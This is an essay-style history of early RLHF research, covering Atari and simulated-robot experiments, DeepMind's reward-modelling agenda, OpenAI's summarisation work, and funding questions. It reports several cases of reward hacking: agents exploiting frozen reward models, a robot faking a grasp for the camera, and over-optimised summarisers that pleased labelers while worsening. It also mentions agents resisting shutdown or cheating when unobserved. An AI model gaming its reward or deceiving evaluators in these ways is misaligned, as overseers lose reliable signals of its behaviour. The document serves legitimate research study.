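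In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft, which had also invested in 2021, announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. According to Courthouse News, Altman testified that Microsoft provided $13 billion in support over several years in exchange for early licences to commercialise OpenAI's technology and access to its intellectual property. That sum is nearly a hundred times the donations in the tax filings, but it came far too late to have paid for the early RLHF papers.

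### A donation-funded team with a base model built for investors

Suppose donations cover a safety team's salaries and labelers, but the team uses a base model that its employer built to attract investors. If the team then makes fast progress, did it do so without commercial money?

Irving's team was in something like this position. Jack Clark of OpenAI told TechCrunch in March 2019 that OpenAI had been talking to everyone involved about the capped-profit plan for more than a year, which probably covers much of the time it spent building GPT-2. Brockman's notes from 2017 suggest that OpenAI expected impressive results to bring in funds. He guessed that raising money would be a "totally diff world" after two projects then under way, a robot hand and a team of five Dota players. It is unclear whether OpenAI had similar hopes for GPT-2, but the model is unlikely to have hurt its chances with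 investors.

Whether money is commercial depends on the motive of whoever provides it. A donor who helped pay for GPT-2 expected no return, even if OpenAI hoped the model would later impress investors. The team's budget and its base model were therefore both non-commercial, to the extent that donations paid for them. But the two can be classified separately. If venture capitalists had paid for GPT-2, the base model would have been commercial and the budget would still have been non-commercial.

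The team's budget understates the resources it had, which complicates the funding explanation. Christiano already had the basic method in mid-2017, but the LSTM prototype went nowhere, probably in part because the language model was too weak. Two years later, the team could start from GPT-2, a valuable resource whose development it didn't have to pay for.

The base model GPT-2 would probably have existed without investors, since OpenAI built it before Microsoft's investment and while it still depended heavily on donations. The full GPT-3 programme probably would not have. The period from 2017 to mid-2019 is therefore the fairest test of the third premise. Some commercial money was still involved in those years, mainly the salaries Google paid the DeepMind authors and, to a lesser extent, whatever the first capped-profit investors contributed in early 2019.

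Even in that period, RLHF was well funded without commercial money. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was so much larger than its other grants for reducing AI risk that it felt it had to explain the difference. Many alignment researchers elsewhere had neither a donor of that size nor colleagues building GPT-2. RLHF's early history is therefore evidence, at most, that a small team with generous donors could move quickly before investors arrived.

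## Games and simulated robots, 2017 to 2018

RLHF produced its first results in video games and simulated robots, because an attempt to use it on language models in 2017 failed. Two sets of experiments, from 2017 and 2018, show how well the method worked at the start and how easily researchers could tell whether it was working.

### Learning a task without seeing the score

Christiano and colleagues chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that other researchers already used to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. Each came with a reward, such as points in a game or a formula based on a robot's position and speed. The team withheld this reward from the agent, which had to learn the goal from comparisons alone.

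Sampling, labeling and training ran at the same time, on clips lasting one to two seconds. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, which gave the reward model its initial training data. The rest were collected at a decreasing rate as training went on.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The reward was the average of their scores. To choose which comparisons to request, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed labelers the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

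Most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a description of each task and spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. Before judging Atari clips, they had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip can confuse someone who has never played.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, though it was less stable. For a robot called Ant, human feedback worked better than feedback from a program that always answered accurately. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. But each result with human labelers came from a single run, while the other results were averages of five runs. One of the researchers also did the labeling for two of the eight tasks because time was short.

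The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. The method did well on Enduro, a driving game in which an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns reward. Labelers favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat one trained on the true score with a standard algorithm. On Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

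The paper's three DeepMind authors, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote more bluntly in their own summary, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout. The paper describes substantial improvement on Breakout, but that was with the program's answers instead of people's.

### Why the results were easy to check

The researchers hid the true score from the agent by covering the score display with a black rectangle, and they withheld other signals, such as the loss of a life, that might have revealed the goal. They could still see the score themselves, so they could evaluate the policy objectively by comparing the agent's score with that of an agent trained on the score directly.

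The score could also replace the labelers. The program that gave accurate answers, which the researchers called a synthetic oracle, looked up which of two clips had earned more reward and replied at once. This let them repeat experiments without paying anyone to watch clips, and remove parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. For example, they found that the robot tasks would have required many more comparisons with single frames instead of clips.

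Using both human and oracle comparisons helped the researchers locate faults. On Qbert, the agent eventually came close to normal performance when it learned from the oracle, so the problem was in the human comparisons rather than the learning algorithm. On many games, human comparisons were about as useful as 40% fewer oracle comparisons. Possible reasons included mistakes, disagreements between contractors and their uneven pace of work.

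Later researchers have kept using this shortcut. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues write in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that research on reward models often relies on synthetic feedback because studies with people are costly and complex.

However, the score could only test whether the method could recover a goal that the researchers already knew from people's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues told the contractors that a robot called Cheetah should move to the right as fast as possible, and that a good player of the shooting game BeamRider should hit enemy ships and avoid getting hit. These instructions closely followed the true reward, so the contractors were applying the researchers' rule rather than expressing their own wishes. A high score could not show that the method would work for its intended purpose, learning goals that nobody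 had managed to write down.

### The backflip

To test that, the researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot, Cheetah, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

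OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the backflip learned from human comparisons with one trained on a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing the reward, but thought the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. The policy trained on human feedback gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

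There was no true score for a backflip, so the researchers published videos. Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, so watching a video was about as quick a check as reading a score. It was less rigorous because the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the results, and they had no number for comparing the elegance of the two backflips, which is partly a matter of taste.

The same post describes a case in which video misled the people giving feedback. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Directly measuring whether the gripper held the object would probably have exposed the failure at once. Human judgement was a good check on the backflip because a backflip is hard to fake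 on video.

### What a run cost

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run. Renting a machine for about a day, at about $700 a month, cost roughly $25. Around 5,000 comparisons took five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns because computing already cost nearly as much as labeling.

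"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also claimed to have cut the human interaction needed by a factor of about 1,000. The exact saving depends on what counts as an interaction. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, or about one step in 180. If each comparison counts as one interaction, there was one for about every 9,000 steps. The claimed figure lies between these two, and either saving was large enough to make the method practical.

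The $61 total covers one run of a system that already worked. It leaves out the six researchers' salaries, the work of building the system, failed runs and the repeated runs needed to trust a result. The total is also based on an assumed minimum wage, and the contractors may have earned more.

An outsider's attempt to repeat the work gives some idea of the time and money missing from the original paper's figures. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding the system alone as a side project. He expected it to take three months, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on computing, 34 times the original paper's figure for a run, and also had access to his university's machines. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

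Rahtz spent much of that time looking for the causes of faults he could see in the results. Training kept failing for a couple of months because he had scaled the rewards and the images incorrectly. The reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout, so it didn't help him find the error. Near the end, he found that settings he had trusted worked in only one run out of three. Training a Pong agent to test a change took about ten hours, but finding out why a change had failed could take weeks.

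His experience is some evidence against the idea that RLHF was cheap and quick to check. One researcher's salary over eight months would be far more than $850, so a small bill for computing and labeling doesn't mean the research needed little money. The footnote supports the narrower claim that testing another idea cost little once the system worked. Even then, money would have made checking faster, because an experienced team with plenty of machines could test several ideas at once.

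### The endless rally

One experiment showed why the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

The comparisons in this experiment came from the oracle, so human error was not the cause. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that the reward model sometimes overrated situations it had received no feedback on, and that training pushed the policy towards those situations. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is defined or learned.

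### Adding demonstrations

Teaching by comparison has two weaknesses. A policy that explores at random may never reach the important parts of a game, leaving labelers with nothing worth preferring. Each comparison also conveys so little that a person provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to solve both problems in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by adding demonstrations from an expert game tester. The policy first learned to imitate the tester and then improved by training against a reward model.

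The experiments used nine games, six from the 2017 work and three in which an agent rarely finds a reward by chance: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An agent received up to 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours to make, though most came from a synthetic oracle. With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that had only comparisons made no progress.

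The table gives average scores from the version with the most feedback. That version generated extra comparisons automatically by treating the tester's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

| Game | Human tester | Agent trained on the learned reward | Agent trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
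| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Both agents in the table were given the tester's demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman performance on Pong and Enduro, but the tester played Pong poorly and never finished a recorded game ahead. The agent trained on the learned reward did worse than the one trained on the true score in seven games, and by a wide margin in some. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air.

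Scores on the games that both papers used also show no clear general progress since 2017. Without demonstrations, the new system's score rose from 20 to 100 on Breakout and from 0 to 1,600 on Enduro, but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on BeamRider and from 13,000 to 5,800 on Qbert. The researchers had switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which probably explains much of the change in both directions. Progress was clearer on the games that need exploration and in understanding how the method fails.

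Some failures came from the labelers. People gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which made little difference in most games. Labelers did more damage when they tried to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More careful labeling would not have fixed these failures, since the labeler was consistently rewarding the wrong thing. Ibarz and colleagues could detect them because they could plot the learned reward against the true score.

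They also tested reward hacking directly by freezing the reward model from a successful run and using it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. This happened even though starting with a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. Anyone who could see only the predicted reward would have thought these runs were excellent.

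Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, labelers could mark down a bad behaviour once it became common. The researchers concluded that continuing human feedback was an effective defence in Atari games. They could tell when it had worked because they could check the game's true score.

Their appendix lists seven ideas that did not help. One was to let the reward model and the policy share part of their networks, since both had to learn to interpret the same images, but this made training unstable. The team could try an idea, watch the score and drop it, whereas the checking explanation is that alignment research is slow because people cannot tell which ideas are bad.

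### Why safety researchers wanted the method

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out DeepMind's agenda for turning the method into a general approach to alignment. The purpose of the work was to create agents that behave as their users intend, not to achieve high Atari scores. They began by noting that games are useful for research because progress is easy to measure. But tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in score, and the goal exists only in the user's intentions.

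They hoped that a good enough reward model would deal with a class of safety problems at once, such as agents resisting being switched off, causing irreversible side effects or cheating when nobody was watching. A user could teach the reward model to give these behaviors low scores instead of writing a rule against each one.

This plan rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. This seemed plausible because machine learning had already learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The researchers acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, though asking for an explanation may help.

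"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for results too complex for people to judge unaided. Suppose a user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing every draft would take far too long, so other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the user could train the assistants by reward modelling too.

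The agenda also required that training an aligned agent cost no more, and work no worse, than training any other kind. Otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned agents. DeepMind's researchers wanted a method that could compete commercially, but they gave a safety reason for wanting it. In the dispute over whether RLHF was really capabilities research, the method's later usefulness in products therefore doesn't show that they had a different aim.

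They expected some versions of the work to cost much more than an Atari run. When discussing how to use existing recordings of human behaviour, they estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.

Leike and colleagues called reward hacking through flaws in the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. In a comment on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing the work, Wei Dai argued that human judgement may itself be reliable only in familiar conditions, which a very capable AI system could quickly change. Better reward models would not solve this problem. Leike agreed that it was important but considered it outside the scope of the agenda, which focused on aligning one agent with one user. The evidence that reward hacking could be avoided in practice came from simple grid worlds,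 Atari games and simulated movement, where success was much easier to measure than in running a business.

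## Text and summaries, 2019 to 2020

Researchers could use an Atari game's score to check what an agent had learned from human comparisons, but summaries have no score. When OpenAI's team moved from games to language, it had to ask people whether the results were good, and those people came from the same pool of labelers whose comparisons had trained the model. The team's first attempt at summaries, in September 2019, failed in a way that the labelers' judgments could not reveal. In a second attempt a year later, the team used larger models, gave the labelers much closer attention, and mostly succeeded.

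### Changing a model's style

Ziegler and colleagues began with an easier task than summarization. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a short excerpt from a book and had it write roughly one more sentence. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" of four possible continuations or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive.

The researchers also ran a version in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers and always chose the continuation it rated most positive. Like the synthetic oracle in the Atari work, the classifier could also score the finished policy. A smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these automatic labels to do nearly as well as a model trained directly on the classifier's score.

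Real labelers had to supply far fewer comparisons. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's descriptive writing to the untuned model's 86% of the time, and its happy writing 88% of the time. They also preferred its happy writing to that of a model trained on the Amazon classifier 77% of the time, so human judgements worked better than an automatic substitute. On this task, collecting 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

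Each of these win rates came from 1,024 excerpts, with three labelers voting on each. That sample is large enough to measure the win rate of one trained model to within about two percentage points. But the researchers left error bars off their chart because repeating the training could have produced a better or worse model, and they had no estimate of how large the difference might be.

### A summariser that copied

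For summaries, the team used two collections of text. One contained Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), a short summary of the post. The other contained CNN and Daily Mail articles with the highlights published alongside them. The team trained the model on 60,000 human judgements for each collection, then asked labelers to compare its summaries with several alternatives.

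| Alternative | Trained model's win rate, Reddit | Trained model's win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

In the first three rows, a fairly small language model did very well. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a huge margin. But the model lost to a simple rule, which was to copy the first three sentences of the source text.

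The model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they chose which sentences to copy. For example, the Reddit model began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "okay". Skipping these openings may not have come from the human comparisons, since GPT-2 also did it before it had seen any.

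The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each collection and checked whether the source supported every statement. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. Those from the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries were accurate for 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining sentences that did not belong together. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a labeler who followed them would often have preferred a dull but accurate extract to a fluent summary with errors.

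That does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers were saving time by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is much faster than working out whether a paraphrase is faithful.

### Why the win rate could not reveal the problem

The labelers who evaluated the model came from the same company, Scale AI, as those who trained it, and followed the same instructions. If they rewarded copying during training, they would reward it again in the evaluation, so the model's win rate would rise as it learned their shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it showed that the model had satisfied its labelers, but not that the labelers had judged what the researchers cared about.

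A 96% win rate against human writers was too high to be believable, which suggested a problem but did not show its cause. The researchers had a program count how many sentences and short strings of words in each summary also appeared in the source. They also looked at where in the source the copied words came from, read samples themselves, and used ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the machine's version. The copying model scored lower on ROUGE than the one fine-tuned on human-written summaries, even though the labelers had preferred the copying model.

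None of these checks took much work. Counting copied sentences requires only a short program and no labelers, but someone first has to suspect copying. The researchers labeled outputs themselves throughout the project, but they were uneasy about publishing figures based on their own judgements and did so only for the accuracy check on 30 texts.

A look at how often people made the same choice also shows how far the labelers were from the researchers. An appendix to the 2019 paper gives these rates of agreement:

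| Who chose | Positive style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text reports the figures for two labelers as if they were for a researcher and a labeler, so the appendix is more reliable. Two people guessing among four options would agree 25% of the time. Agreement of 38% is therefore poor, but less so than it would be with two options, where guessing gives 50%.

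On summaries, labelers agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the researchers. This could mean that many of them used the same shortcut, but the samples were small enough that the gap could also be due to chance. Even two researchers picked different summaries almost 40% of the time. One summary might be accurate but miss the point while another captured the point but contained errors, and people weighed these faults differently.

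Quality was harder to control because the team collected comparisons while the policy trained. Scale had to assess its labelers as their answers came in, and by the time it identified a careless one, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended, sometimes well after.

### The sign error

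Another failure in the same project would have been obvious to anyone who looked. While reorganising its code for the style task, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labelers would rate worst. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Because the team had instructed labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

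The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the bug only after the run had finished. Reading a few outputs would have exposed it within seconds, but nobody who could stop the training was reading them. The researchers suggested letting labelers halt a run themselves, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

### Working with the labelers

In the second attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, as the 2019 paper had recommended. This gave them time to check the labelers' work before using it.

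The researchers also became much more involved in the labeling. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions for others. They recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them to complete a training course, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss difficult cases on a video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which gave labelers less reason to take shortcuts.

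To change how people read the summaries, the project required labelers to write down what they thought each one meant before they saw the original post. Someone who has just read a post can easily fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing that it would confuse anyone who hasn't.

Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four. On the comparisons the researchers had checked most thoroughly, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time over all the training data. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

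The 38% and 77% figures can't be compared directly, because guessing gives 25% with four options and 50% with two. It is fairer to compare where each figure falls on a scale from guessing (0%) to perfect agreement (100%). For researchers and labelers judging Reddit summaries, this rises from 17% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, or to 46% using the estimate for all the training data. For pairs of researchers it hardly changes, from 48% in 2019 to 46% in 2020. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 figures leave out cases in which either person had no preference, and because the summaries differed between the two years. Still, it suggests that the task had not become much easier and that the labelers had moved closer to the researchers' standard.

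The researchers deliberately used their own judgement as the standard for a good summary. This worked because few people object strongly to a researcher's idea of a good Reddit summary. Stiennon and colleagues warned that researchers' labels would probably not be an appropriate standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that the groups affected should help to set the standard.

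Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed particular comparisons. Human judgement of summaries can therefore be quite consistent, but only if people spend time on it. A quick vote from one labeler was much noisier, agreeing with the researchers 72% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised this to 77%.

### Better summaries, and longer ones

Over the project, the team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used them to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, each already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. It did better than a model ten times its size that had only the supervised fine-tuning, whose summaries labelers preferred to the human-written ones 43% of the time.

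The larger model trained on comparisons won about 70% of the time, but it wrote longer summaries than people did. A longer summary can cover more of a post, and labelers tended to like that. The researchers had limited this effect in advance by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Afterwards they fitted a statistical model to predict a labeler's choice from which system wrote each summary and how the lengths compared, and used it to estimate the result if both summaries had been equally long.

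With length held equal, the larger model's win rate against human writers fell by about five points, to around 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The improvement was therefore real but smaller than it appeared from the headline win rate, and the researchers could discover this only because they knew to test for length.

They also checked for copying. About 46% of the two-word sequences in the larger model's summaries also appeared in the original post, compared with 49% before the model trained on comparisons. For the smaller model, training on comparisons raised the figure from 49% to 53%. The 2019 paper had counted whole sentences, so the numbers cannot be compared directly, but training on human preferences no longer produced models that did little besides copy.

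Stiennon and colleagues then had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles, and labelers rated the summaries out of seven. The larger model averaged 5.25, close to the 5.4 for a model of the same size fine-tuned on news, and the Reddit-trained model's summaries were little more than half as long. It would probably have done worse on such different material if it had only learned the quirks of labelers reading Reddit posts.

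On news, however, the first three sentences of the article again scored highest, at 6.23. This time the researchers investigated by sampling 143 comparisons, and they found 20 in which labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the human-written summary. In 13 of these the human-written summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The highlights on news websites are often written for people who have already seen the headline, and the researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable.

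The original team had blamed the labelers for preferring copied news to the human-written version, but that preference was therefore probably justified in part. The human-written Reddit summaries used in 2019 also included many very short ones, which the later team found to be low quality and removed. Part of the implausible 96% win rate may have come from comparing the model with these poor summaries. The labelers' shortcuts were still a problem, since the 2019 researchers themselves thought the copying model's summaries were fairly poor.

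The later team also avoided some of the difficulty by training only on Reddit posts. It chose them mainly because simple copying does so well on news that more sophisticated methods can improve on it only slightly.

### Pushing the reward model too far

A reward model is still imperfect even with better labelers, so Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train a policy against one before its scores stopped reflecting human preferences. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

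At first, training harder against the reward model produced better summaries. Beyond a certain point, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, labelers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. One over-trained policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models. Later studies measured this decline in more detail.

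Optimizing too far for ROUGE also lowers quality. In another experiment, the researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE to choose, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model trained on human comparisons.

Other tests exposed weaknesses in the reward models. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time, but it undervalued edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. The smaller one usually gave a summary a higher score when the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships, where the question would often have been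 appropriate.

The human preference check worked well in the over-optimisation experiment. The reward model was wrong, but the labelers could see that the summaries were bad, so a new round of comparisons revealed the error. New comparisons would not have helped with copying in 2019, because the labelers were wrong as well as the model.

### What took money and what took care

The 2020 project cost much more than an Atari run. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 specialised processors running for a day. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor, that would have cost about $23,000. Labeling the training data took thousands of hours, and every thousand would have cost $15,000 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. Even a total of 2,000 hours would have averaged nearly two minutes per comparison, against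 three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips.

By these rough figures, the labeling and the final training run probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, or perhaps a little over a hundred thousand, not counting the researchers' salaries, failed runs and the cost of building the base models. That is far more than the $61 estimated for an Atari run in 2017, but small next to a donation of $10 million a year.

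Many of the improvements needed little money:

| Change since 2019 | What it mainly required |
|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons in batches | Care, and it made the system simpler |
| Removing poor posts and very short or long summaries | Care |
| Starting from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | Care, since the 2019 team had already tried it |
| Training, supervising and replacing labelers | Both, in wages and researchers' time |
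| Using base models with up to 6.7 billion parameters | Money |

Stiennon and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so nobody can say exactly which of them stopped the copying. The 2019 results give some indication. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. However, its summaries were accurate for just 11 of 30 Reddit posts, and labelers preferred the copying model 80% of the time. This simple change to the training prevented most of the copying, but it did not teach the model to paraphrase accurately or make labelers prefer its paraphrases.

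Larger base models probably supplied much of that ability, and better-supervised labelers rewarded it. If so, the fix required both money for larger models and careful supervision of labelers. Spending more on labels alone would have helped less. Doubling the number of comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network improved it by about 1.8. In 2019, more comparisons from labelers who favored copying would presumably have reinforced the copying.

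The experiment left open whether comparisons were the best use of labelers' time. To test this, the researchers would have had to pay labelers to spend an equal number of hours writing good summaries, then fine-tune a model on those, which they decided was too expensive. Their supervised models learned instead from summaries written by Reddit users. The experiment therefore shows only that careful comparisons worked better than free summaries of uneven quality.

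### What universities managed with less

Researchers at universities in Germany and Israel, with German public funding, also tried to learn a reward for summaries. Their paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first and reported a similar experiment. They trained the reward model on ratings that other researchers had already collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, instead of hiring labelers.

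They first showed why a new reward was necessary. Other researchers often trained summarisers to maximise ROUGE, but human raters approved of only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good. For the best learned reward, the figure was 56%. This reward used the same formula as OpenAI's reward models to turn preferences into scores, applied to pairs of summaries with different ratings.

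Böhm and colleagues then trained two summarisers on the learned reward. Five people read summaries of 30 articles and rated the first system 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. Three people read summaries of 20 articles from the second system and from a version of it trained on ROUGE. The version trained on the learned reward got the higher rating for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE version for 15%. These tests were far smaller than OpenAI's, which used 1,024 texts per comparison, but the differences were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

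In one respect this was a cleaner success than OpenAI's first attempt, since the learned reward did what the researchers wanted. But the task was less demanding. They used reinforcement learning only to select sentences from the article, so copying could not count as a failure. In the second system, a separate component that did not learn from the human ratings rephrased the selected sentences. The reward model used BERT, a language model that Google had released, without fine-tuning it. Böhm and colleagues explained that they had too little data to do so and that it would have taken a lot of computing resources.

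Translation researchers had got useful results from even fewer judgements. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an experiment in which university students judged 800 machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated translations out of five, and fourteen chose between pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to improve a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The gain was modest, but the data cost very little.

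Their results also complicate the case for comparisons. Students agreed with one another about equally often whether they rated translations or compared pairs, and the ratings were slightly more consistent than the comparisons after the researchers adjusted for some students being harsher than others. A reward model trained on ratings also predicted translation quality better than one trained on pairs. OpenAI had found the opposite when it tried scores out of ten, but its labelers' standards shifted as the policy changed during training. The Heidelberg students judged a fixed set of translations, so that problem did not arise.

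eBay had far more data but less success. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, worked with 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to translated product titles. Half the titles had a full five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the users' scores. Customers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the whole shopping experience, and training on their stars did not reliably improve the translations. A record of which titles people clicked on after a search did help, because a shopper looking for a bicycle lock cares whether the title describes one.

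The two translation studies are not perfectly comparable, because the eBay titles were mostly strings of keywords and harder to judge than sentences from a talk. But 800 careful judgements improved translation while 148,000 careless ones did not, which agrees with OpenAI's experience that the labelers' attention mattered more than the number of labels.

Small budgets were enough to show that a reward learned from people could beat the standard automatic measures, and to study when human judgements are reliable. They were not enough to train a large language model against such a reward, gather new judgements of its output and repeat the process until people preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Part of the reason may be that the university teams wanted to study other questions, but Böhm and colleagues named resources as a constraint.

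All these groups could check their results with automatic measures, human readers or both, yet none of the others got as far as OpenAI's team, which gives some support to the funding explanation. A large research grant might have covered the labeling and the final training runs, but a university would have had more trouble matching OpenAI's supply of base models. The safety team made the next step cheaper for others by publishing its comparisons and the code for running its 1.3-billion-parameter models.

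## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: from experiment to product

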